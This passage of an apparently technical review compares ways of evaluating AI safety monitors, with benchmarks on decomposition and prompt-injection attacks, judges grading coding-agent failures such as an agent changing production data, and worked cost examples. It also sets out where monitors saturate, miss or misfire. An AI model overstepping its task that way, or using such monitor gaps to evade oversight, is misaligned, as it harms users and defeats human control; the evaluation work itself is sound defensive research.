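A fixed false-alarm limit also gives a monitor no credit for staying well below it. In the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 55% of one kind of attack at its only usable threshold, with no false alarms on a small sample of harmless transcripts. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the same prompt, caught 96%. If Luna raised false alarms on the full 10% of harmless transcripts that the limit allows, and one transcript in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 240 false alarms for each additional attack it caught. Haiku would be the better monitor for anyone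 unwilling to accept that many, but the reported recall makes Luna look much better.

The result also depends on which harmless cases the test set includes. Cunningham and colleagues included many borderline prompts that only seem harmful, and expected far more false positives on them than on typical traffic. So when two papers both report recall at a 1% false positive rate, one may be using a much stricter limit than the other.

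Some evaluations report several measures and leave the reader to weigh them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia) compared 28 commercial and open systems on detection rate, false positive rate, speed and price. For harmful content, the best specialised filters detected about 95%, against 94% for large general-purpose models, with at most 2% false positives, and cost about a tenth as much. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the general-purpose models were more accurate but cost 10 to 50 times as much. The cost parameter θ does not include the cost of running the monitor, so a deployer has to add that separately. The running cost can exceed the cost of false alarms if flags are cheap to resolve.

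### Apollo Research's comparison of 16 judges

The measures described so far treat each case as either dangerous or harmless. In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research instead asked 16 language models to grade the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent sessions, on the 1-to-10 scale described in the first section. Apollo had a language model insert five kinds of failure into real coding sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and broader safety and security problems. It gave the 16 models each whole session and told them which kind of failure to grade, but not where the failure was or how severe it was meant to be.

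Apollo scored the judges on two measures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of the sessions matches the reference ordering, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the reference grade. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90. With extended reasoning switched off, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both had a rank correlation of 0.89 and were off by about one grade on average.

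Mean absolute error and rank correlation don't account for the base rate or for how serious different errors are. Mean absolute error treats grading a 2 as a 3 the same as grading an 8 as a 7, but if a deployer reviews everything graded 8 or higher, only the second error changes whether an item is reviewed. Rank correlation doesn't depend on a threshold either.

Two judges can rank sessions identically but select very different numbers of sessions at the same threshold, like two monitors with the same ROC curve but different calibration. If judge B grades every session two points lower than judge A, B needs a threshold of 5 to select the sessions that A selects at 7.

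Apollo found systematic differences in how judges graded. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to grade severely and the Claude models leniently. Some judges graded minor failures too high and serious ones too low, so no single shift in scores would correct them. In one of two sessions that Apollo described in detail, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed production data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a file that others could see, after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

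| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference grade | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 both score the first session higher than the second, but GPT-5.4 gives both sessions higher scores than Opus 4.8 does. At a threshold of 7, GPT-5.4 flags the first session and Opus 4.8 flags neither. At a threshold of 5, GPT-5.4 flags both and Opus 4.8 flags only the first. A company that replaces one judge with another therefore needs to choose a new threshold, even if the new judge ranks sessions better. No threshold can separate the two sessions with GPT-5.5, which gives both a 7, or with Sonnet 4.6, which gives both a 2.

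The same judge can also be stricter about some kinds of failure than others. Mean absolute error varied by up to about 0.9 grades between the five kinds, so using a single threshold for all of them may in effect apply several policies.

Averaging the grades of different judges improved both rank correlation and error. The pair of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85. Averaging several runs of one model helped much less, because it reduces random variation but not the model's bias. The errors of models from the same company were often strongly correlated, and every winning combination included models from different companies. Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller on new sessions.

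The main weakness is that language models also produced the reference grades. A multi-stage pipeline of several models graded each session using information about the inserted failure. Apollo adjusted the pipeline until its grades agreed with staff judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. Apollo acknowledges that a judge can still do well by sharing the pipeline's biases. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 correlated more closely with each other (0.93) than any judge did with the reference, so models can agree for reasons other than being right. Results for the top of the scale, which even tolerant deployers care about, come from 45 sessions with a grade of 10. Because Apollo chose how many failures to insert, the results can't show how many false alarms a threshold would raise in ordinary use.

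### The misuse-monitoring benchmark of October 2026

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, a tool's output contains malicious instructions for the agent. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Gemma 4, a language model, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools for the decomposition attacks, and it completed recorded agent runs for the injection attacks. The main monitors gave each message they read a rating from 1 to 10, and a transcript was flagged if any rating reached the threshold.

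The benchmark also scores the timing of a monitor's first flag, giving credit only if it falls within the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending a phishing email, to message 68, where it mails the stolen data to the attacker.

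The next table shows results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Pramod and colleagues chose separate thresholds for recall and timing, in each case the best one that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUROC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| User and tool messages, with worked examples in the prompt | 0.907 | no usable threshold | – |
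| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.925 | no usable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes selected by a first model | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The second monitor has a slightly higher AUROC than the first but can't meet the limit, because it gives 15% of harmless transcripts its highest score. Any threshold that flags anything flags at least that 15%, which Pramod and colleagues call the saturation floor. The floor was far higher for some monitors on prompt injections, where even the harmless transcripts contain malicious instructions, which the agent ignores. The monitor that rates overall intent gave 63% of these harmless transcripts a 10, and its AUROC was only 0.52. When the same model was asked to rate the agent's latest action instead, AUROC rose to 0.985 and recall to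 99.7%.

Coarse scores also leave gaps between the false-positive rates a monitor can achieve. Haiku 4.5 returned one whole number per message. When it rated the conversation's overall intent, a threshold of 10 flagged no harmless transcripts and a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7%, with no rate available in between. Averaging five ratings, as Pramod and colleagues did for Gemma, allows steps of 0.2, but five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack still had no usable threshold when the limit on flagged harmless transcripts was 2%. They chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most monitors could operate, so it reflects what the monitors could do rather than how many false positives deployers can tolerate.

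A deployer can fill such gaps by randomising, as Provost and Fawcett proposed for classifiers. Flagging everything that Haiku rates 10 and a random 73% of what it rates 9 would give a false positive rate of 10%. A monitor with a floor of 15% can't distinguish between its most suspicious transcripts. The deployer can still meet the 10% limit by acting on a random two thirds of them, but would miss a third of the attacks among them.

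A sudden drop in the number of distinct scores a monitor gives is a warning sign, though a large number doesn't guarantee a good monitor. With one prompt, Qwen3.6 used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10. Pramod and colleagues recommend reporting the number of distinct scores alongside AUROC, since it reveals such failures without labels.

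The timing results are harder to interpret. Nearly all the uncredited flags came too early, and the metric treats an early flag as no better than no flag. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation for the attack, such as drafting the phishing message, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was plainly unjustified. A deployer who wants to stop attacks might want the other twenty. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also inflated the timing scores, by about 0.12 on average for Gemma on decomposition attacks. When thresholds were instead fixed in advance on other harmless transcripts, the monitor that reads only the current message overtook the one that reads the whole conversation and rates the latest action (0.33 against 0.26).

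Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the attack transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. At thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless traffic, monitors that rate the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these refusals with most models. Counting refused requests as harmless would therefore give a much higher false positive rate than the benchmark's main results suggest.

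### Activation monitors as alarm policies

In an October 2026 study, Gao measured how well AUROC predicts recall at a threshold a deployer could set in advance. The study covered four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would follow injected instructions (the test described in the first section), and predicting whether an agent would fail a task in a customer-management program. For each task, Gao compared a monitor based on visible text, a probe of the model's activations, and a combination of the two.

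Gao set the thresholds using separate calibration data and required 95% confidence that each would flag at most 5% (or 10%) of new harmless cases from the same distribution. The simplest such threshold is the highest score among the harmless calibration cases. It fails the 5% limit only if all of those cases score below the top 5% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ for m independent cases. This probability falls below 5% once m reaches 59, so the 5% limit requires at least 59 harmless cases. The 10% limit requires at least 29. With more cases, a developer can choose a lower threshold and still meet the requirement.

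The results for the combined monitor were:

| Task | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Actual false positive rate | Recall at 10% limit | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Injected instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| Failed tasks | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

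Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor achieved it. AUROC was a fairly good guide to which of the three monitors was better on a given task. For high-stakes requests and refusals, the combined monitor had the highest AUROC and the highest or joint-highest recall at both limits. For injected instructions, the probe had the highest AUROC but the lowest recall at the 10% limit.

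AUROC was a poor guide to how much a monitor would catch. The monitor for high-stakes requests had a higher AUROC than the one for refusals but caught a smaller share of cases, partly because Gao had only 69 harmless cases to calibrate it. This forced a cautious threshold that produced far fewer false alarms than the limit allowed. The monitor for failed tasks had a respectable AUROC, but its 23 harmless calibration cases were too few for either limit. The monitor for injected instructions had enough calibration data, but the data apparently weren't representative. A threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 20%.

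Gao also found a case in which AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive limit moved in opposite directions. Training the refusal probe specifically for false positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at the 10% limit from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory and used test data Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

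Adding activations to the text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 for refusals, so the study doesn't show that activation monitors are useless. Gao did not measure the costs of reviewing or blocking, so the results don't show which monitor has the lowest expected cost for a particular deployer.

### Murphy diagrams for AI monitors

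As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a Murphy diagram for an AI safety monitor, though one could exist in work that is hard to find. The work by Apollo, Gao, and Pramod and colleagues doesn't include one.

Two neighbouring studies plot scores across a range of thresholds. *Probability Contracts* (2026) plots elementary scores for probabilities that language models report, at 199 evenly spaced values of the threshold θ from 0.005 to 0.995. A safety team would need a finer grid near zero, since the lowest value corresponds to a miss 199 times as bad as a false alarm. The study also gives the exact points at which the curves can jump, which makes it possible to check for dominance at a finite number of points. In a separate analysis of when to defer a decision, a pattern that held at five costs did not hold across 99. Tammet and colleagues draw Murphy diagrams for formulas that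 combine probabilities, with the cost of a review as a share of the loss it prevents on the horizontal axis. A monitor's deployer needs that quantity, but the diagrams describe simulated situations rather than a monitor.

Much of the data needed to draw Murphy curves exists. Pramod and colleagues stored the monitors' scores for every message and plan to release them, so others can apply any threshold or measure without rerunning the monitors. To draw the curves, an evaluator would first have to convert the scores into probabilities, for example with the PAV algorithm, and replace the benchmark's share of attacks with a realistic base rate.

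## A worked comparison of two monitors whose curves cross

This example is invented so that readers can check every number by hand. Two monitors score the same 10,000 outputs of an AI system, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the higher score | 50 at probability 0.9 | 450 at probability 0.2 |
| Dangerous outputs among them | 45 | 90 |
| Outputs with the lower score | 9,950 at 0.0055 | 9,550 at 0.00105 |
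| Dangerous outputs among them | 55 | 10 |

Both monitors are calibrated. A catches fewer than half of the dangerous outputs, but its alarms are nearly always right. B catches twice as many as A, but four out of five of its alarms are false.

### The loss at every cost ratio

Take a deployer who flags every output with a probability above θ, and suppose that θ is between 0.0055 and 0.2. With A, the deployer flags 50 outputs. Five of these are false alarms, which cost θ each, and 55 dangerous outputs get through, which cost 1 − θ each. The total loss is

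5θ + 55(1 − θ) = 55 − 50θ.

With B, the deployer raises 360 false alarms and misses 10 dangerous outputs, so the total loss is

360θ + 10(1 − θ) = 10 + 350θ.

The two losses are equal when 400θ = 45, or θ = 0.1125. At this value, a miss is about 7.9 times as bad as a false alarm. B is better for deployers who consider a miss worse than that relative to a false alarm, and A is better for those who consider it less bad.

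Outside this range, at least one of the monitors leads the deployer to treat all outputs alike.

| θ | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00105 | More than 954 | 9,900θ | 9,900θ | Tie |
| 0.00105 to 0.0055 | 180 to 954 | 9,900θ | 10 + 350θ | B |
| 0.0055 to 0.1125 | 7.9 to 180 | 55 − 50θ | 10 + 350θ | B |
| 0.1125 to 0.2 | 4 to 7.9 | 55 − 50θ | 10 + 350θ | A |
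| 0.2 to 0.9 | 1/9 to 4 | 55 − 50θ | 100 − 100θ | A |
| Above 0.9 | Less than 1/9 | 100 − 100θ | 100 − 100θ | Tie |

In the first row, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that even a 0.1% chance of danger justifies a flag. The deployer flags everything with either monitor, so neither is worth running. In the last row, a false alarm is more than nine times as bad as a miss, and the deployer flags nothing with either monitor. In the second row, a deployer using A still flags everything, because even the outputs A scores as safest are dangerous 0.55% of the time, while a deployer using B can leave 9,550 outputs unflagged.

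The Murphy curves therefore cross once. The ROC curves also cross once, as the theorem by Dimitriadis and colleagues requires for two calibrated monitors. A's ROC curve runs straight from the origin to its one useful operating point (0.05% false positives, 45% recall) and then straight to the top right corner. B's runs to the same corner through its own operating point (3.6% false positives, 90% recall). A's curve is higher at false positive rates below about 1.9%, and B's is higher above that.

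### How the usual measures rank the two monitors

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0059 | 0.0082 | A |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.60 | 0.33 | A |
| Recall with at most 1% false positives | 0.45 | 0 | A |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.0357 | 0.0304 | B |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.93 | B |
| g-mean² | 0.45 | 0.87 | B |
| Recall with at most 5% false positives | 0.45 | 0.90 | B |

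None of these figures is wrong. The measures disagree because they give different weight to the two sides of the crossing.

The Brier score puts 89% of its weight on values of θ above 0.1125. Most of A's advantage comes from θ between 0.2 and 0.9, where B's users flag nothing. More than a quarter of that advantage comes from θ above 0.5, the range for people who would rather miss a dangerous output than raise a false alarm. The log score gives more weight to low θ, where B has the advantage.

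The threshold that maximises F1 equals half the highest F1. It is 0.30 for A, which suits a deployer who considers a miss 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.16 for B, which suits one who considers a miss about 5 times as bad. Both ratios are below 7.9, where the curves cross, so both fall in the range where A is the better monitor.

When a monitor gives only two different scores, its AUROC is (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2, so a percentage point of recall counts as much as a percentage point of false positive rate. Because there are 99 harmless outputs for each dangerous one, AUROC ranks the two operating points as a deployer would if they considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By a similar calculation, g-mean² corresponds to considering a miss roughly 100 to 220 times as bad. Both measures therefore rank B higher.

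Recall at a fixed false positive limit depends on whether the limit is above or below 3.6%, B's false positive rate. A 1% limit allows 99 false alarms, but B produces at least 360, so it has no usable threshold. Acting on a random share of B's flags would meet the limit, but it would raise B's recall only to 25%, well below A's 45%.

### What settles the ranking

When the curves cross, neither monitor is better for every deployer, but most deployers still have a clear choice. A company that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm has θ = 0.05, so its loss would be 52.5 with A and 27.5 with B. It doesn't need to know the ratio precisely, since B is better at any ratio from 7.9 to 954.

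Deployers can also agree on a monitor without agreeing on θ. Suppose each considers a miss worse than a false alarm, by a ratio that varies among them from 20 to 500. The corresponding values of θ, from 0.002 to 0.048, are all below the crossing, so B is better for every deployer. Its advantage is 26 at a ratio of 20, rises to 43 at about 180, and falls to 9 at 500.

If the range is 5 to 20 instead, it includes the crossing. An evaluator can still report how much each wrong choice would add to the loss. Choosing B when the true ratio is 5 adds about 22, and choosing A when it is 20 adds about 26. Because these amounts are similar, the choice depends on which ratio is more likely.

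When one monitor has to serve deployers on both sides of the crossing, the deployers need to agree on a weighting. Suppose one team has θ = 0.3, another has θ = 0.05, and they produce equal numbers of outputs. A's losses are 40 and 52.5, and B's are 70 and 27.5. The average is slightly lower for A (46.3 against 48.8). But elementary scores don't account for the size of the stakes. If the stakes are twice as high for the more cautious team (θ = 0.05), the weighted averages become 48.3 for A and 41.7 for B, and the company should buy B.

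Real curves may cross more often than these two. Provost and Fawcett cite a study by Andrew Bradley that compared six learning methods on six medical data sets and found no method that was best under all conditions on any of them. In Provost and Fawcett's own work on credit-card applications, the best method changed three times as the slope that represents costs and base rate increased, from bagged decision trees to naive Bayes, back to the trees, and then to naive Bayes again. When curves cross several times, knowing the range of cost ratios is enough to choose a monitor only if the whole range lies between two neighbouring crossings.

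A fixed review quota can also determine the ranking, because neither θ nor calibration matters then. Monitor A finds more dangerous outputs if the quota is below about 230 reviews for the 10,000 outputs, and B finds more if it is higher.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, gives a similar example with two classifiers from different runs of one agent. In the example, a hypothetical team sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and loses $10 on each false alarm and $100 on each miss.

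| Cases reviewed each month | Positives found, AUROC 0.770 | Positives found, AUROC 0.747 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

The classifier with the higher AUROC finds more positives at two of the three capacities. But the stated costs imply that a review is worthwhile only if the case has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being positive. Of the three capacities, only the one with 5,000 reviews costs less than reviewing nothing, and there the classifier with the lower AUROC saves about $4,500 more a month. A team that can choose among these capacities should therefore use the classifier with the lower AUROC and review 5,000 cases. The study describes its figures as illustrative because it selected and scored both classifiers on the same data.

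### Using both monitors

A company that can run both monitors doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose B flags all 50 outputs that A flags. Then B flags 400 outputs that A doesn't, and 90 − 45 = 45 of these (11.25%) are dangerous.

This share equals the θ at which the curves cross. For θ between 0.0055 and 0.2, the choice of monitor affects only the 400 disputed outputs, and flagging them is worthwhile if more than a share θ of them are dangerous. (If A flagged some outputs that B didn't, the crossing would still be at 45/400, the extra dangerous outputs that B flags divided by its extra flags. But there would be no actual group of 400 outputs with that danger rate.)

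The company can therefore sort outputs into three groups: those that both monitors flag (90% dangerous), those that only B flags (11.25%) and those that neither flags (0.1%). A deployer with θ below 0.1125 acts on the first two groups, and one with θ between 0.1125 and 0.9 acts only on the first. At every θ, the combined monitors' loss equals the lower of the two Murphy curves, so the combination dominates both monitors.

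Provost and Fawcett recommend the same approach for any number of classifiers. Their hybrid keeps every classifier on the ROC convex hull and selects one when the costs and base rate become known. They prove that this minimises expected cost under all conditions. A deployer who still can't state the costs can adjust the hybrid by trial and error, moving one way along the hull after too many false alarms and the other way after too many misses.

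Combining the probabilities with a formula is riskier than counting outcomes in each group. Tammet and colleagues show that multiplying the odds from two sources is correct if both sources are calibrated, start from the same base rate, and use evidence that is independent given the outcome. Unless the base rate is one half, the product must also be divided once by the base-rate odds, because each source already includes them. The next table applies three formulas to the example.

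| Flagged by | Actual share dangerous | Average of the probabilities | Product of the odds, uncorrected | Product of the odds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 55% | 69% | 99.6% |
| B only | 11.25% | 10.3% | 0.14% | 12.1% |
| Neither | 0.10% | 0.33% | 0.0006% | 0.06% |

The uncorrected product is the most harmful. It gives the disputed outputs a probability of 0.14%, so a deployer with θ = 0.05 would not intervene on any of them and would lose all the benefit of running B. The corrected product comes much closer, but its probabilities are too extreme for the other two groups because the monitors' evidence isn't independent. The safest method is to label a sample from each group and use the observed frequencies.

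When B flags every output that A flags, running B first can also save compute. Suppose A is a language model that takes a lot of compute and B is a probe that takes little. The company can run B on everything and A only on the 450 outputs that B flags. This cuts A's workload by 95.5% without changing any decision for θ between 0.1125 and 0.2. Deployers with θ between 0.00105 and 0.1125 don't need A at all.

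Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system of this kind. It uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's classification otherwise. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and even a version with about a fiftieth of Flash's running cost did better than Flash. The error bars were wide, and the result applies only to the paper's weighting of false alarms and misses.

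Using two monitors together can give a lower loss than using either alone if they catch different dangerous outputs. Suppose that A flags five of the ten dangerous outputs that B misses, and that B flags none of A's five false alarms. If we flag every output that either monitor flags, we would catch 95 dangerous outputs and raise 365 false alarms. At θ = 0.05 the loss would be 23.0, compared with 27.5 for B alone.

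Such gains may be small in practice. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and all 21 pairs of them on 344 harmful requests, which a Gemma model refused when the wording was blunt but answered when it was softer. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best single monitor missed 153 of these requests. The best pair missed only 108 when each monitor kept its own 1% threshold and either could raise the alarm. But this raised the false positive rate to 1.8%, at which the best single monitor missed only 116.

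Karne held each pair of monitors to a joint false positive rate of 1%. No pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm did better than the best single monitor. Averaging the two scores helped in only one pair, which let 133 requests through. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These results don't contradict the advantage of choosing a monitor according to θ, since Karne compared all the combinations at a single false positive rate. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a second monitor will catch what the first one misses.

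### A lower base rate moves the crossing

The crossing at 7.9 depends on the base rate of 1%. B has a false positive rate 3.59 percentage points higher than A's and a recall 45 points higher. At a base rate o, the two monitors cost the same when a miss is

k = (0.0359/0.45) × (1 − o)/o

times as bad as a false alarm. The following table assumes that the error rates stay the same.

| Base rate | Ratio at the crossing | Share of A's flags that are correct | Share of B's flags that are correct |
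|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 99% | 73% |
| 1% | 7.9 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 800 | 8% | 0.25% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, A is now better for deployers who consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but B is still better for those who consider it 500 times as bad. Knowing that the ratio lies between 20 and 500 is therefore no longer enough to choose a monitor. At a ratio of 20, A becomes the better choice when the base rate falls below about 0.4%.

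On a test set in which half the outputs are dangerous, the crossing would be at a ratio of only 0.08. B would look better to almost every deployer, including many who should use A on ordinary traffic. If an evaluator's estimate of the base rate could be off by more than a factor of ten, so could their estimate of the crossing, however large the test set is.

Both monitors also lose their calibration if they keep reporting the old probabilities. At a base rate of 0.1%, a deployer with θ = 0.05 would still act on B's flags because B reports 0.2, even though only 2.4% of the flagged outputs are dangerous. The loss for 10,000 outputs would be 19.1 with B and 5.5 with A, compared with 9.5 from flagging nothing.

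### When B reports the wrong probability

Suppose the base rate is again 1%, but B's score for its 450 suspicious outputs is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Its AUROC is still 0.93 because the ranking of outputs hasn't changed. But deployers with θ between 0.2 and 0.6 now flag all 450 outputs when they should flag none. At θ = 0.5, they raise 360 false alarms and miss 10 dangerous outputs, for a loss of 185. Their loss would be 50 if they flagged nothing and 30 if they used A.

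B's Brier score rises from 0.0082 to 0.0154, worse than the 0.0099 of a monitor that always reports the base rate. Its log score rises to 0.0454, so A now has the better log score too. But deployers with θ below 0.2 make the same decisions as before, so those who consider a miss 20 to 500 times as bad as a false alarm should still choose B.

For these cautious deployers, a probability that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high, though recalibration would fix both errors. If B's reported probability were 0.05 instead of 0.2, deployers with θ between 0.05 and 0.1125 would stop acting on its flags. At θ = 0.1, B's loss would double from 45 to 90, making A the better monitor with a loss of 50. The crossing would move to θ = 0.05, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

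### Sampling error with 100 dangerous outputs

The estimates of recall depend on only 100 of the 10,000 outputs in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 36% to 55% for A and 83% to 94% for B. These intervals don't overlap, so B almost certainly catches more, but it is less certain where the curves cross.

If B flags everything that A flags, the curves cross where the intervention threshold equals the danger rate among the 400 outputs that only B flags. Of these outputs, 45 are dangerous, so the 95% interval for that rate is 8.5% to 14.7%. The curves could therefore cross anywhere between the points where a miss is about 5.8 and 10.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A deployer who considers a miss 20 times as bad can still choose B with some confidence, but one who considers it 8 times as bad can't tell which monitor is better. For the second deployer, choosing the wrong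 monitor would add little loss, because the two monitors' losses are nearly equal near the crossing.

An interval for the difference in losses at each θ, like the bands that Ehm and colleagues draw on their Murphy diagrams, gives a similar answer. At θ = 0.05, B's advantage is 25, give or take 13. At θ = 0.1 it is 5, give or take 12, so we can't tell which monitor is better there. Testing for dominance over all values of θ together requires the methods described earlier. All these intervals assume that the outputs are independent. If many of the dangerous outputs came from the same few sessions, the true uncertainty would be larger.

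The estimate for the upper end of B's useful range is even rougher, because it depends on the dangerous outputs that B missed, and there were only ten. B is better than flagging everything up to an estimated ratio of 954, but the true limit could be anywhere from about 520 to 2,000.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten dangerous ones. If five of those were in dispute, the interval for the crossing would run from a ratio of about 30 to about 220. An evaluator can add dangerous examples to measure recall more precisely, but then has to estimate the base rate from other data.

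In a real comparison, a crossing can easily be due to chance. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, the probe caught 50% and the text-based monitor 38% at thresholds meant to limit false positives to 5%. At thresholds meant for 10%, the text-based monitor caught 67% and the probe 65%, but the text-based monitor's actual false positive rate was also higher (5% against 2%). If 1% of requests were high-stakes, the text-based monitor would raise about 150 extra false alarms for each additional request it caught. The small gain in recall is also doubtful. At the same 10% limit, Gao estimated a much larger difference of 7.6 percentage points between the text-based monitor and one that combined text with the probe, and its 95% interval still ran from −2 to 22 points.

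## When the value of an alarm depends on the intervention

In the worked comparison, cautious deployers did better with monitor B because it caught twice as many dangerous outputs as monitor A. That reasoning assumes every catch prevents harm. If the response to a flag often fails or comes too late, the extra catches are worth less and may not justify the false alarms that come with them. In 2026 several groups tested what happens when a system acts on its alarms, and some monitors with excellent detection scores made outcomes worse.

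### Assumptions behind the elementary score

The elementary score equals a deployer's loss, in units of L, only under four assumptions:

- The deployer makes one decision about each action, to intervene or not, and this decision does not affect other actions.
- Every intervention costs the same amount, C.
- Every dangerous action that gets through does the same harm, L.
- Intervening always prevents that harm.

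Deployments of AI monitors often break these assumptions. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent usually tries another approach, so one block may not stop it from reaching the same result. A deleted production database does more harm than a deleted branch. Offline monitors flag actions that the agent has already completed.

Suppose an intervention costs $50 and a dangerous action does $1,000 of harm, so θ = 0.05. If intervening works with probability e, it saves q × e × L on average for an action with probability q of being dangerous. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

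q > C/(eL) = θ/e.

If the intervention works only half the time, the best threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. Intervening at a danger probability of 8% would cost the deployer $50 and save an average of $40. If the original threshold θ is above 0.5, the new threshold exceeds 1 and the deployer should never intervene.

A single threshold still works as long as e is the same for every action. It fails when e varies:

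| | Chance of danger | Chance that blocking works | Average saving | Gain after paying $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8% | 90% | $72 | +$22 |
| Action 2 | 30% | 10% | $30 | −$20 |

The deployer should block only action 1, but any threshold low enough to flag action 1 also flags action 2. With a threshold on danger, the deployer's best option is to flag both, for a total gain of $2 instead of $22. Recalibration wouldn't help, because both probabilities are already correct. The deployer needs to rank the actions by q × e.

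### Interventions that spoil good runs or cannot save bad ones

Most of the experiments concern agents that fail at a task, not agents that do something dangerous, but the decision has the same form. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, allow for interventions that do damage. Let p be the share of runs that fail without a monitor, r the share of those that succeed once the monitor can intervene, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that now fail. The change in the success rate is

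p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). The right-hand side has the form of a cost parameter, with d as the cost of a false alarm and r as the cost of a miss. But r and d describe whole runs, so they also depend on when the monitor raises its alarms.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. They then used its alarms to undo an agent's latest action. On a set of hard factual questions, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and left GLM-4.7's at 70%. A third agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the monitor, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate.

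Interventions helped slightly when the agent usually failed. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. With r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the break-even failure rate was 82%, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test, the best variant, which added a warning instead of undoing the action, raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

A failure predictor can also flag the runs that an intervention is least likely to save. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding agent that solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a score based only on whether a problem is hard predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90. Out of 100 runs, 45 fail on hard problems and 5 on easy ones. Retrying the 45 would fix 4.5 of them on average. Retrying the 5 would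 fix the same number with a ninth of the retries, but the score doesn't flag them.

The results were similar for real coding agents. A score based only on how often other models failed each problem had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the agent's work. Those predictors added nothing measurable once Shi and Assunção accounted for problem difficulty and model identity.

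### Predicting failure and predicting the gain from intervening

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a deployer loses by predicting the probability of failure instead of the gain from intervening. That gain is the expected utility of intervening minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue. The probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues.

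Ordinary logs record only the result of what the system did, so they can't show what another choice would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed ALFWorld agents to the same point in a task and ran each option from there. The agent could continue, hand the task to the simulator's built-in expert planner, or quit. Success added 1 point to the utility score, failure subtracted 1, a handover subtracted 0.05, and each step subtracted 0.01. Quitting scored 0. They defined regret as the difference in utility between the best of the three options and the one chosen.

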